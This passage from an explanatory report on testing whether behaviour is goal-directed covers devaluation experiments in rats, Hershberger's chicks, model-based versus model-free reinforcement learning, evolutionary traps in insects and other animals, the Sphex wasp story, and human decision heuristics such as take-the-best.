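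| Injection before the test | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Salt water | Mostly the place | Mostly the turn |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | No preference | Mostly the turn |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | Mostly the place | Mostly the place |

Rats given salt water switched from going to the place to making the turn as training went on. After two weeks of practice, rats with the caudate nucleus inactivated went to the place again (bottom right cell), so they had not forgotten where the food was, even though the practiced turn had taken over. Someone who tested only normal rats on day 16 would have seen just the turn and might have concluded that they did not know where the food was.

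A rat that heads for a place isn't necessarily pursuing food, because it could go to a familiar spot out of habit. In 2018, Kosaki, Pearce and McGregor combined the two kinds of test by letting rats fill up on the food before starting them from the opposite arm. Most rats made the old turn after this prefeeding, but they slightly favored the place without it. In that maze, at least, going to the place depended on wanting the food, and making the turn did not.

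### Chicks that chased their food away

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, built an environment in which walking toward food was exactly the wrong thing to do.

He tested forty young chicks, four days old when their training began, that had learned to eat from a cup in a long, narrow runway. Photocells tracked each chick's shadow, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. For twenty experimental chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did. For twenty controls, it moved half as far. If a chick starts at distance *d* from the cup and walks a distance *x* toward it, while the cup moves *g* times as far, the new distance is

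$$d + (g-1)x.$$

With *g* = ½, walking 10 centimeters toward the cup brings it 5 centimeters closer. With *g* = 2, the same walk leaves it 10 centimeters farther away, and the chick can reach it only by walking away from it. The walls moved with the cup for half the chicks in each group, and the cup moved alone for the other half. Each chick had ten attempts a day for ten days, and one minute per attempt to reach the food.

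| What moved | Success when the cup moved twice as far | Success when it moved half as far |
|---|---|---|
| The cup and the walls | 22% | 94% |
| The cup alone | 35% | 99% |

Most of the experimental chicks ran after the food and drove it away, day after day. Five of the ten whose walls moved never got beyond the easiest starting position, 7.6 centimeters from the cup. The controls also faced a moving cup, so movement alone does not explain the failures. On the last day Hershberger switched the motor off, and every group succeeded on at least 96 percent of attempts. Evidently the experimental chicks were hungry enough, could see the cup and could walk to it, which rules out a general capability failure.

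In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson used these chicks to illustrate two criteria for goal-directed action. The belief criterion requires the behavior to depend on knowledge of the action's outcome, so it should change when the action's effect changes. The desire criterion requires the behavior to depend on wanting that outcome, so it should change when the outcome gains or loses value. Contingency degradation tests the first criterion and devaluation tests the second. A chick that approached because it believed this would get it food should have stopped once approaching drove the food away. The chicks had a hundred chances to learn this and did not, so Heyes and Dickinson concluded that the behavior failed the belief criterion.

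The chicks persistently corrected their course and chased the cup as far as the apparatus allowed, and someone who saw only this might well have taken it as evidence of a goal. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it won't eat is also persistent. Nagel's criteria concern whether a system keeps reaching its end state despite disturbances. Heyes and Dickinson add that the animal should stop, or even do the opposite, when its action no longer serves the outcome or the outcome is no longer worth having. A marble in a bowl fails both of these added criteria, since the bottom of the bowl has no value to it that could be reduced.

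Hershberger interpreted the result differently. He was testing William Powers's theory that animals act to keep their perceptions close to an intended state. He argued that the chick intends to see the cup loom larger, and its legs automatically do whatever normally produces that view. When the effect of each step is reversed, the automatic correction increases the error, which keeps growing. In his view, the chicks had an intention but couldn't choose the movements that would carry it out. He and the two psychologists largely agree about the mechanism but disagree about whether a creature with a fixed means to an end counts as pursuing that end. By the definition of a goal used here, most of the chicks were not pursuing the food.

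One chick, which Hershberger labeled No. 3, learned to face the wall and sidestep without looking at the cup until a strip of glitter tape above the cup appeared in front of it. It then lowered its head and ate. It succeeded on 54 of its last 60 attempts. But whenever it stopped in the wrong place and lowered its head, it chased the cup away like the other chicks. It had found a routine that avoided the problem, but its ordinary approach response had not changed.

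The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that the chicks still got food on around 30 percent of attempts, which may have been enough to sustain a belief that approaching gets food. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, replied by citing a pigeon that had learned to peck at a lit spot because it signaled food. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the pigeon pecked. Over some trials the pecking died out, so food followed the spot again, and the pecking returned. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in forty trials. If it had been acting on a belief about what pecking achieves, getting food when it didn't peck should have encouraged it to keep holding back, but each run of food started the pecking again.

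That argument is strong for the pigeon but applies to the chicks only by analogy. The chicks for which only the cup moved did improve at first and then get worse, which looks a little like half a cycle. But these chicks could reach the food by going to a piece of tape that marked the right spot on the wall, and Hershberger thought they got worse because, as they became better at this, they began turning toward the food too early. All the chicks were also very young and had hardly walked anywhere before, so their failure is weak evidence about what adult birds can learn.

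An animal can also fail the desire criterion despite having a goal, if it has not discovered that the outcome's value to it has changed. Heyes and Dickinson point out that an experimenter might make a rat thirsty instead of hungry, expecting it to work differently for sugar solution, and see no change. Earlier experiments by Dickinson and Dawson had shown that the change appears if the rats have previously consumed sugar solution and food pellets while thirsty. Otherwise they apparently do not know what the solution is worth to them in that state. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, found the same with reduced hunger, which had no detectable effect on pressing unless the rats had already eaten the pellets when less hungry.

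### Stored values and computed values

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from reward, offers a precise version of the distinction. A *model-free* learner keeps a running estimate of how good each action has been and has no record of what the action leads to. In the simplest case, after taking action *a* and receiving reward *r*, it updates the stored value *V*(*a*) by

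$$V(a) \leftarrow V(a) + \alpha\,[\,r - V(a)\,],$$

where *α* is a learning rate between 0 and 1. A *model-based* learner stores the probability *P*(*o* | *a*) that each action leads to each outcome *o*, and separately how much each outcome is currently worth, *u*(*o*). It works out the value of an action when it needs it:

$$V(a) = \sum_o P(o\mid a)\,u(o).$$

Suppose a rat's left lever gives a grain pellet with probability 0.8 and its right lever gives a sugar pellet with probability 0.6, and each pellet is worth 1. After long training, both learners value the left lever at about 0.8 and the right at about 0.6, so both prefer the left. The experimenter then makes the rat ill after it eats grain away from the levers, so that a grain pellet is now worth −1.

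| | Left lever (grain) | Right lever (sugar) | Preferred lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either learner, before devaluation | 0.8 | 0.6 | Left |
| Model-free, after devaluation | 0.8 | 0.6 | Left |
| Model-based, after devaluation | −0.8 | 0.6 | Right |

The model-based learner switches on its first press, but the model-free learner can't, because its stored value of 0.8 contains no information about grain and it has not pressed the lever since the illness.

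Delivering the food during the test would soon make the two learners indistinguishable. With a learning rate of 0.1, one repulsive pellet lowers the model-free value of the left lever from 0.8 to 0.62, and a second lowers it to about 0.46, so both learners then prefer the right lever. A test without food has a smaller version of this problem, because each unrewarded press also lowers the pressed lever's stored value by a tenth. Three such presses lower the left lever's value to 0.58, below the right lever's. But this happens whichever food the experimenter has spoiled, so comparing animals with different spoiled foods, as Adams and Dickinson did, still separates the explanations.

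When several steps lie between an action and its outcome, as in a maze, a model-based learner has to look ahead. The value of action *a* in situation *s* is then

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\Big[u(s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big],$$

where *s*′ is the situation that follows and *γ*, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later outcomes. This resembles the minimax player's search, without an opponent. If a door closes, the learner changes the relevant probability and the new route follows from the calculation.

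A learner could pass a devaluation test with a simpler method. For each action, it could store a forecast of the outcomes that eventually follow, and multiply the forecast by their current values. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a successor representation. A learner that uses one responds to devaluation immediately, but if a door closes farther along the route, its forecasts stay wrong until it has experienced the change. Momennejad and colleagues reported in 2017 that people adjusted more readily to changed rewards than to changed connections between situations, which suggests that people rely partly on stored forecasts. So devaluation shows that an animal connects its action with a particular outcome, but a blocked route is a better test of whether it can work out another way to reach that outcome.

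*Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* asks whether the psychologists' distinction captures what Shah meant by goal-directed behavior. Its main example is the two tic-tac-toe players, with the searching program as the model-based one. A commenter objected that some of the strongest game-playing programs choose moves without searching through a model and still seem goal-directed. He also mentioned a hard-coded program that has no model but can solve any simple maze of a certain type by following the right-hand wall. The objection is fair if "goal-directed" has only its predictive meaning, since a model-free learner with broad enough training can meet that standard. Devaluation tests something narrower, whether the system adjusts to a change in the outcome's value before it has any experience of acting under that change.

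### Practiced people and mixed control

The rat experiments suggest that long practice turns people's actions into habits too. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty reported such a result in 2009. Volunteers pressed buttons for snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, but those trained for three days kept pressing.

Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018) tried in five experiments to make people less sensitive to devaluation by training them for longer, and failed each time. Two experiments used versions of a task in which people act to avoid something unpleasant, one measured how often people respond by mistake for a worthless outcome, and two were independent replications of the 2009 experiment. A joint study by four laboratories, published in 2022, also found no overall effect of training, though an exploratory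 analysis suggested that practice may have made less stressed participants more habitual.

One explanation is that the habits form but people override them. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) trained people to press particular keys for particular symbols, changed some of the pairings, and controlled how long the participants had to prepare each response. People who had practiced extensively often pressed the old key when they had to answer very quickly, but pressed the right one when they had slightly more time. An unhurried devaluation test would have missed the habit. Packard and McGaugh found the reverse on day 16, when a practiced turn concealed the rats' knowledge of the place.

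Another weakness of the test is that experimenters infer a habit when they find no devaluation effect. They may find none because the goal-directed process is weak, because the procedure did not reduce the outcome's value, or because the experiment was too small to detect the effect. De Wit and colleagues raise the possibility that people with compulsive disorders, who sometimes keep responding for devalued outcomes, have poor goal-directed control rather than unusually strong habits.

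Hommel (2021), in *GOALIATH*, doubts that goals and habits belong to two separate systems. He warns that observers readily attribute goals to anything that moves in a suitable way. His examples include simple wheeled vehicles imagined by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, in which a few connections between light sensors and motors produce what looks like preference or fear. Hommel does think that people's actions depend on the effects they expect. In some experiments, people started an action faster when its expected effect matched it, for example by appearing on the same side. But he proposes that many influences, such as bodily needs, acquired needs and instructions, compete to select each action, and that what looks like the pursuit of one goal is a compromise among them.

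However many systems there are, a single animal can pass the test with one behavior and fail it with another. In the amphetamine study, rats with an aversion to their food pressed the lever as often as the controls when no food came, but they checked the food tray less often in the same session. The drop in tray visits shows that the devaluation had worked. This difference isn't enough to call the visits goal-directed and the presses habitual, because the visits have met only the desire criterion. Going to a place where food appears is close to what Hershberger's chicks did, and the rats were not tested in a setup where approaching the tray drove the food away.

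## Evolved behavior in habitats that selection never met

Hershberger built a runway in which food moved away when an animal approached it. People unintentionally change wild animals' surroundings just as drastically when they build roads, light up beaches or throw away bottles. An animal can't observe how many surviving offspring a choice will give it, so it relies on cues that were correlated with survival or reproduction where its ancestors evolved. If the habitat changes quickly, the animal can keep following a cue after that correlation is gone. Biologists call this an *evolutionary trap* when the animal then prefers an option that harms it.

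Robertson and Blumstein, in *How to disarm an evolutionary trap* (2019), ask for two findings before anyone calls a situation a trap. Animals must prefer the option to the available alternatives, and those that choose it must survive or reproduce less well than those that choose something else. Writing *A* for how attractive an option is and *W* for the average number of surviving offspring it yields, the conditions are

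$$A(\text{trap}) > A(\text{alternative}) \quad\text{while}\quad W(\text{trap}) < W(\text{alternative}).$$

Biologists also recognize a milder form, the equal-preference trap, in which animals treat the good and the bad option alike.

### How a cue loses its connection

A habitat can get worse while the cue that attracts animals to it stays the same. The Be'er Sheva fringe-fingered lizard kept settling in its preferred habitat after people planted trees there, and the trees gave the lizard's predators places to perch. One of the species' two remaining populations died out.

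A new object can also produce the same cue, or a stronger version of it. Solar panels reflect light much as water does, and aquatic insects lay eggs on them. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl toward the brighter horizon, which on a dark beach is usually over the sea. Where there are street lamps, many crawl inland instead and die from exhaustion, dehydration, predators or traffic.

Sometimes both changes happen together. Salmon lay their eggs below certain dams because restoration work has made the riverbed there more suitable, but late in the season the dams restrict the flow and many of the young die.

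These differences affect what we can learn about goals from a trap. A lizard in the planted habitat may have no sign that anything has changed until a predator catches it, so its choice is weak evidence of whether it would avoid the danger if it could detect it. The robot whose dock had moved behind a box presented the same problem. A trap based on imitation is more informative when the animal can sense both the imitation and the real thing. If the animal still prefers the imitation, the cue is probably controlling its behavior.

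### Bottles, asphalt and oil trays

In the best-known trap, male jewel beetles tried to mate with the squat brown beer bottles that drivers threw onto roadsides in Western Australia (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983, *Beetles on the bottle*). According to KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013), the two biologists found males on three bottles, then laid four more on open ground. Two of these attracted beetles within half an hour, and six males mounted the bottles in all. None let go until the biologists removed it, and one held on while ants bit its genitals. The bottles were dry, so the beer was not the attraction.

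Female jewel beetles are large, golden brown and dimpled, and the bottles had small bumps near the base that caught the light in a similar way. Gwynne and Rentz suggested that the males responded to the color and the reflections, but they had too few bottles and beetles to separate these features. According to Scientific American, wine bottles of a different brown attracted no males, but a wine bottle may differ from a beer bottle in more than its shade. Mitchell (2016), in *Fluoro orange the new red light symbol for randy beetles*, reported that the beetles had since been attracted to fluorescent safety equipment. That would suggest color matters more than bumps, though the evidence comes from a news report rather than an experiment.

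Gwynne told Live Science, in *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles* (2011), that males can afford the occasional mating error because sperm is cheap. Suppose a successful mating is worth *b*, a wasted attempt costs *c*, and an object with the right appearance is a female with probability *p*. Mounting it pays on average if

$$pb > (1-p)c, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{c}{b+c}.$$

If a mating adds 20 times as much to a male's fitness as a wasted attempt takes away, he benefits on average from trying anything with more than about a 5 percent chance of being female. In the beetles' home environment, nearly everything large, brown and dimpled was a female, so males that tried to mate with any such object lost very little. A bottle has no chance of being female, and a male that doesn't let go wastes hours on it instead of a few moments.

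Nobody has confirmed that the manufacturer freed the beetles by removing the bumps, although KUNC and Robertson and Blumstein both state that it did. Rentz said that Gwynne had written to the brewery and received no answer, and that later bottles had no bumps. Gwynne added that a television program had credited their research with the change, but that they could not verify this. According to Scientific American, nobody had studied the effect of the bottles on the beetle population. The field observation is good evidence that males prefer bottles strongly enough to stay on them, but the loss of offspring, which is the second half of the definition of a trap, is an inference.

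Mayflies are a better-controlled case. They mate in swarms and lay their eggs on water, but Hungarian biologists kept finding them laying on a dry asphalt road beside a mountain creek. Entomologists had assumed that the swarms use roads as landmarks. That would explain why mayflies swarm there but not why they lay eggs there, since they don't normally lay on their landmarks.

Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, laid sheets of different materials on the road and repeatedly counted how many mayflies landed on a patch 10 centimeters square in 30 seconds. The table shows the totals for three evenings.

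| Evening and species | Shiny black plastic | Other surfaces |
|---|---|---|
| May 23, 1996, *Rhithrogena semicolorata* | 530 | Shiny white plastic 10, aluminum foil 4 |
| June 17, 1996, *Rhithrogena semicolorata* | 217 | Slightly shiny black cloth 38, matt white cloth 3 |
| May 6, 1997, *Epeorus silvicola* | 241 | Matt black cloth 1, matt white cloth 0 |

Mayflies ignored white plastic and foil, which are shiny but not dark, and matt black cloth, which is dark but not shiny. A surface that is both dark and smooth reflects light that vibrates mostly in the horizontal plane, as water does, and the biologists concluded that mayflies find water by this horizontally polarized light. They measured no difference in temperature between the surfaces, so warmth doesn't explain the choice. On the asphalt, the insects gathered most densely over the darkest and smoothest patches. The biologists saw mayflies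 laying eggs there but did not count how often. A single packet contains 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, all of which die on a road.

Whether this counts against a goal of laying eggs in water depends on what else a mayfly can sense. If it can recognize water only by polarized light, it is in the same position as the animal that couldn't tell sweet berries from poisonous ones. But the females touched the road several times before laying, so they had a chance to detect that it was dry. The experiment doesn't show whether they couldn't feel the difference or felt it and laid anyway.

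The cue can also attract insects more strongly when it is exaggerated beyond its natural range. Natural water polarizes roughly 30 to 80 percent of the light it reflects, while glass buildings, cars and asphalt can exceed 95 percent. Robertson, Keddy-Hector and colleagues tested the effect of higher polarization in *Susceptibility to ecological traps is similar among closely related taxa* (2018). They put oil-filled trays in five shades from white to black beside five tributaries of the Hudson River, 5, 10 and 50 meters from the bank. The trays polarized 16, 28, 51, 87 and 99 percent of the light, so two resembled natural water and two exceeded it. The researchers rotated the trays every 20 minutes to keep position from affecting the result, and caught 6,720 aquatic flies. The catch rose with polarization in all seven families common enough to analyze, and was largest in the trays that exceeded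 natural levels, though in two families the preference leveled off or reversed slightly at the highest polarization.

Insects that lay eggs in water could safely prefer the most strongly polarized reflection as long as nothing on land polarized light more than water did, so selection did not favor an upper limit. Robertson and Blumstein report that adding a white grid to solar panels stops insects from laying eggs on them. The grid breaks up the polarized reflection but leaves the panel as dry as before, which is further evidence that the insects respond to polarization.

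### The digger wasp and the beaver

For decades, cognitive scientists and philosophers have used a digger wasp, *Sphex*, as their standard example of behavior that only looks purposeful. The wasp drags a paralyzed cricket to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects again. In the usual version of the story, the experimenter moved the cricket forty times and the wasp never took it straight in. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined "sphexish" for this rigidity, and Dennett used the story repeatedly over about thirty years.

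Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the story to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published the experiment in 1879. Fabre moved one wasp's cricket forty times, and each time she inspected her burrow again. The other wasps he tried in that colony did the same. But in a second colony of the same species, after two or three repetitions, a wasp seized the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight into the burrow, and her neighbors sooner or later did so too. The next day, at another site, the wasps repeated the inspection every time.

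The American naturalists George and Elizabeth Peckham later tried the test on an American *Sphex*, which also took her prey straight in after several repetitions. In a 1931 popular biology book, H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells described Fabre's forty trials and the Peckhams' contrary result in the same paragraph. The engineer Dean Wooldridge retold the story in 1963 without mentioning the Peckhams or naming Fabre. He compared the wasp's routine to a computer subroutine, which suited his readers, who worked on computers and brains and rarely knew the insect literature. Later writers quoted him as their only source.

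Keijzer traced the experiments up to 1985 and found that the results had always been mixed. Many wasps skip the burrow visit after a few trials, and in some cases there are practical reasons for repeating it, since a moved cricket is a sign that something has been near the burrow. Keijzer suggests that people like the story partly because it can be used to argue both that human minds differ deeply from insect minds and that they don't. He also thinks it engages an automatic human tendency to sort things into agents and non-agents.

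Even if every detail of the popular version were true, forty trials with one wasp would be much weaker evidence than they sound, because whatever made her fail once was probably still there the next time, as with the robot on the carpet. Trying a second colony was more informative than the last thirty-nine repetitions. The behavior of the wasps that changed does not show that they had a goal either. They got the cricket into the burrow by skipping the inspection, which fits the pursuit of that outcome, but an inspection response that weakens with repetition would produce the same result. An experimenter could try to separate these explanations by letting the wasp make several inspections in a row undisturbed, which should weaken a tiring response just as much without giving her any reason to skip the visit.

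The sound of running water can prompt beavers to build, but they also respond to other cues. In the 1960s the Swedish zoologist Lars Wilsson played recordings of running water to captive beavers, and they piled sticks and mud near the loudspeaker although there was no leak to stop. Popular accounts turned this into a rule that beavers build wherever they hear running water. In experiments by Wilsson and the French zoologist P. B. Richard, however, beavers often took a long time to start building at a loudspeaker, and they eventually plugged pipes that drained their pond silently through an underwater inlet several meters upstream of the dam. Beavers also often leave a noisy spillway open when the water is high.

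Beavers respond both to a loudspeaker that plays the sound of a leak where there is none and to a pipe that drains water silently. A beaver that followed sound alone would ignore the silent pipe, so sound is only one of several cues, and something connected with the loss of water also affects what beavers do. They may feel the current at the inlet or notice the falling water level. Their response to the silent pipe therefore rules out the explanation that they follow only sound, but it does not prove that they represent a full pond as their goal.

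### Animals that adjust, and what learning adds

Many animals cope well with new predators and foods. Some succeed on the first encounter, often because an old cue still works, as the hum of the dock did for the robot. Their success can then look like the pursuit of an outcome by new means when it isn't. Greggor and colleagues (2019) note in *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* that prey tend to respond correctly to an unfamiliar predator if it resembles a familiar one. Australian bush rats, for example, defend themselves more strongly against new predators that are closely related to ones they know.

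Learning is more likely to be flexible pursuit of a goal, because an animal that learns can abandon a cue that no longer helps it. Northern quolls, small Australian marsupials, are at risk from poisonous, invasive cane toads. A quoll that eats a small toad and survives will afterwards avoid the large ones that would kill it. Some primates have learned to deactivate snares, and birds have learned to open milk bottles, although their species had no ready-made response to either.

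Greggor and colleagues argue that animals often cannot learn to escape evolutionary traps. To learn, an animal has to perceive the cue, respond to it, experience the outcome and connect that outcome with its response. A frog that lays its eggs in a pond and leaves does not see the pond dry up early and its tadpoles die. A quoll whose first toad is a large one dies from the poison, so it cannot learn to avoid toads. Minnows in muddy water do not see a new predator well enough to learn about it. An animal used to erratic rewards may mistake a long run of bad results for ordinary bad luck.

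Past conditions also affect whether an animal tries alternatives at all. Suppose a familiar food is worth 5 units a day. Another food is worth 12 on good days and nothing on bad ones, and 40 percent of its days are good, so it averages only 4.8. If good and bad spells last ten days each, an animal can try the second food on the first day of a spell and stay with it only if it is good. Its average is then

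$$\frac{0.4\times(10\times12)+0.6\times(0+9\times5)}{10}=7.5 \text{ units a day},$$

half as much again as it would get by never trying. If the second food instead changes at random every day, one day's experience says nothing about the next, and each trial costs 0.2 units on average. Greggor and colleagues therefore expect the most sampling in species whose surroundings changed at a moderate rate and in which trying things out was cheap. A species from a place full of poisonous prey may ignore a perfectly good new food, and an observer could mistake its caution for an inability to pursue food by new means.

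Learning can also lead an animal into a trap. Gannets learned to follow fishing boats for discarded fish, which are easy to get but a poor diet for their chicks. Learning lets the birds adjust to new sources of food, but it misleads them when the food they find is no longer good for raising young.

### Does relying on a cue rule out a goal?

Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, argue against a simple contrast between responding to cues and pursuing a goal, because even clearly goal-directed activities in living things start and stop in response to *markers*. A marker, which is close to what this report calls a cue, indicates the object or event that matters without being identical to it. On this view, an animal caught in an evolutionary trap may be pursuing a goal even though it is responding to a cue.

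Their main example is blood clotting, whose goal, on their account, is to prevent dangerous blood loss. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, detect injuries indirectly, by responding to a short, repeated sequence of three amino acids on collagen, a protein that blood normally meets only when a vessel is damaged. Although injuries vary enormously, the sequence is always the same, so a receptor can detect it quickly. The drawback is that a fatty deposit in an artery can expose the same sequence where there is no wound, and the resulting clot may block the artery.

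Animals also stop activities in response to markers. The goal of eating is to supply the tissues with nutrients, but these take hours to arrive. An animal that ate until its tissues had enough would overeat badly, so animals rely on earlier signs, such as a stretched stomach and certain hormones. People do too, and if relying on a marker ruled out having a goal, hardly any living thing would have one.

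The argument refutes the general inference that a system has no goal because it responds to a cue. It doesn't show that every activity with a marker has a goal in the sense used here, which requires behavior to shift when the old means stop working. Platelets on a fatty deposit, for example, do not switch to other behavior. Hill and colleagues describe goal-directed activity and deliberately leave open whether the system "has" a goal. For them, the decisive feature is that the activity can go right or wrong, depending on whether it serves survival needs such as nutrition or avoiding predators.

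That standard needs a defense, because somebody has to decide which outcome counts as going right. The philosophers Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy raised this objection to Nagel in 1984. In autoimmune disease the immune system attacks the body's own cells, persistently and effectively, so Nagel's account seems to imply that its goal is to destroy the body. Hill and colleagues reply that the goal is still to destroy infectious agents, and that the immune system has pursued it in the wrong place because the body's cells carry markers it can't distinguish from those of an infection. The reply is plausible, but it relies on knowing what immune systems do in healthy bodies, since nobody could infer the goal from the diseased case alone. The same difficulty arises with a frog that snaps at pellets as readily as at flies.

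Hill and colleagues also distinguish markers fixed by inheritance from those an individual can acquire or revise. This distinction matters more for the behavioral test than whether an animal uses markers. The roundworm *C. elegans* finds the bacteria it eats by smell, and some harmful bacteria smell like food. Worms approach these at first, but after a bad experience some of them avoid the same odor. Their response changes in a way that protects them, although the bacteria and the smell stay the same. A male beetle on a bottle showed no such change while observers watched.

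### Which system has the goal?

A mayfly that lays on asphalt never corrects her mistake, but her lineage might. Suppose that one female in a hundred carries an inherited variant that makes her ignore light more strongly polarized than any natural water reflects. The other females lose half their eggs to the road, and the two kinds do equally well in every other respect. If daughters simply take after their mothers, the ratio of variant to ordinary females doubles every generation. After *n* generations it is

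$$\frac{1}{99}\times 2^{n},$$

which passes 1 at the seventh generation, so most females then lay in the creek again. No individual has changed her behavior at any point in her life.

A population can seem to pass the test without its lineage having the goal of getting eggs into water. The old way of getting them there stopped working, and behavior shifted until the eggs were back in water. Selection can produce this shift because it increases whichever available variant leaves more offspring at the time. If no variant avoids the road, behavior does not improve, and the population may die out before one appears.

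Natural selection can itself lead a population into a trap. Michael Singer and Camille Parmesan reported in 2018 that a population of Edith's checkerspot butterflies in Nevada had evolved to lay its eggs on a plant introduced by cattle ranchers. The new plant was the better host while cattle kept the surrounding grass short. When grazing stopped, the grass grew over the plants, the caterpillars died, and the population disappeared within a few years. Each step toward dependence on the new plant had increased the butterflies' reproduction at the time. A system that searched ahead for ways to keep the population alive could at least have kept some butterflies on the old host plant.

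The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued in the early 1990s that individual organisms carry out adaptations and do not strive for fitness, the reproductive success that led selection to favor those adaptations. On this view, a mayfly responds to polarized light but doesn't aim to leave descendants, and people like sugar and fat because those tastes guided their ancestors to scarce nourishment. Traps are strong evidence for this view, because an animal that adjusted its behavior to have more surviving offspring would stop following a cue that left it with fewer, provided it could detect the loss.

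Biologists and philosophers who treat organisms as agents have replied in different ways. The biologist Alan Grafen has argued mathematically that selection tends to produce organisms that behave *as if* they were maximizing fitness, counting their effects on relatives as well as on their own offspring. This is compatible with traps, because the "as if" description applies to the conditions in which the organisms evolved. In his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha argues that it can be reasonable to treat an organism as an agent if its traits all contribute to a single overall goal. He is more doubtful about treating natural selection itself as an agent that picks the best variant, partly because selection often fails to produce the best available result.

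Sonia Sultan, Armin Moczek and Denis Walsh reply differently, emphasizing that organisms actively adjust their growth and behavior to the conditions they meet, so "carrying out an adaptation" need not mean running through a fixed routine. This is a good answer to anyone who takes the wasp in the popular story as a model for all animals. It doesn't show that organisms have fitness as a goal, but they can have other goals, because an adaptation can itself be an ability to pursue something, such as food or a mate, and to change course when the usual way of getting it fails. The rats in Adams and Dickinson's devaluation experiment used an ability of this kind, and their behavior can be explained without assuming they cared how many descendants they would leave.

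## Human decision heuristics when the environment changes

People also rely on a few cues when they can't observe the outcome they care about. A visitor to a strange town may pick the busier of two restaurants, and an investor who knows little about two companies may buy shares in the one she has heard of. Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development call a heuristic *ecologically rational* to the degree that it matches the structure of the environment where it is used. On this view, no heuristic is good or bad in itself. Picking the busier restaurant works where most diners are locals who have tried both, but fails next to a tour bus stop.

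Ecological rationality concerns how well a rule performs in its environment. Even when a rule suits its environment perfectly, the person using it might never notice if it stopped working, or might drop it within a day. To find out which, an experimenter has to change the environment.

### Take-the-best

Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed *take-the-best* in 1996 as a way of judging which of two options scores higher on something unknown, such as next year's profit. A person looks up one cue at a time, starting with the most valid. She stops at the first cue on which the options differ and picks the option that it favors. The validity of a cue is

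$$v=\frac{R}{R+W},$$

where *R* and *W* are the numbers of pairs for which the cue gives the right and the wrong answer, leaving out pairs that it does not distinguish.

Suppose an investor compares four companies by whether their sales are growing and whether they have little debt. Then interest rates jump, and the ranking of the companies' returns changes.

| Company | Growing sales | Little debt | Rank before the jump | Rank after the jump |
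|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| B | Yes | No | 2 | 4 |
| C | No | Yes | 3 | 1 |
| D | No | No | 4 | 3 |

Before the jump, growing sales gives the right answer for all four pairs that it distinguishes, so its validity is 1. Little debt gives the right answer for three of its four pairs, so its validity is 0.75. An investor who checks sales first, and debt only if sales don't distinguish the pair, ranks all six pairs correctly. After the jump, the validity of growing sales falls to 0.25 and that of little debt rises to 1. If she keeps checking sales first, she ranks only three of the six pairs correctly, no better than tossing a coin.

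Using all the information would not have saved her. If the old returns were 4, 3, 2 and 1 percent, the formula

$$\text{return} = 1 + 2\times(\text{growing sales}) + 1\times(\text{little debt})$$

fits them exactly, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and it makes the same three mistakes after the jump. She would do better to notice the change and relearn the cues. If she now checks debt first and counts growing sales against a company, take-the-best gives all six right answers again. Her particular ordering of cues was niche-tuned, but she can reuse the general procedure, and whether she does so is evidence about her goal.

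### New samples and new structure

Much of the evidence for simple heuristics comes from tests on new data, which are easy to confuse with tests in a changed environment. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared several methods on 20 real prediction problems, including professors' salaries and how long different mammals sleep. They fitted each method to half of the objects in a problem and tested its predictions on the other half. Tallying counts the cues in favor of each option and weights them equally, while multiple regression calculates the weights that best fit the first half.

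| Method | Average number of cues looked up | Correct on the half it learned from | Correct on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fitted the known data best and predicted the new data worst of these three. It had *overfitted*, meaning that some of its weights reflected accidents of the first half that did not recur in the second. Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton explained the advantage of simple rules in 2009 by dividing a method's expected prediction error into three parts:

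$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}.$$

Bias is the error that remains on average because the method cannot represent the true pattern. Variance measures how much the method's predictions change from one sample to the next. Noise is error that no method can remove. Suppose a simple rule has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 1, while a flexible rule has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 6. Excluding noise, the simple rule's error is 5 and the flexible rule's is 7. If four times as much data cuts each variance to a quarter, the errors fall to 4.25 and 2.5, and the flexible rule becomes the more accurate one.

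None of this tests for a goal, because both halves of each problem came from the same environment and the cues were equally informative in each, apart from chance. A person who follows a cue regardless of whether it works would predict the second half just as well as a person who would abandon the cue if it stopped working. The jump in interest rates is different because it changes how the cues relate to the outcome. More data from the old market would only have made the investor more confident in the wrong ordering.

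### Recognition where it is a poor guide

The *recognition heuristic* is even simpler. A person who has heard of only one of two options infers that it scores higher. An American who has heard of Munich but not Bielefeld would correctly conclude that Munich is bigger. The rule works for cities because news and conversation mention large cities more often, and it should fail wherever people hear about things for some other reason.

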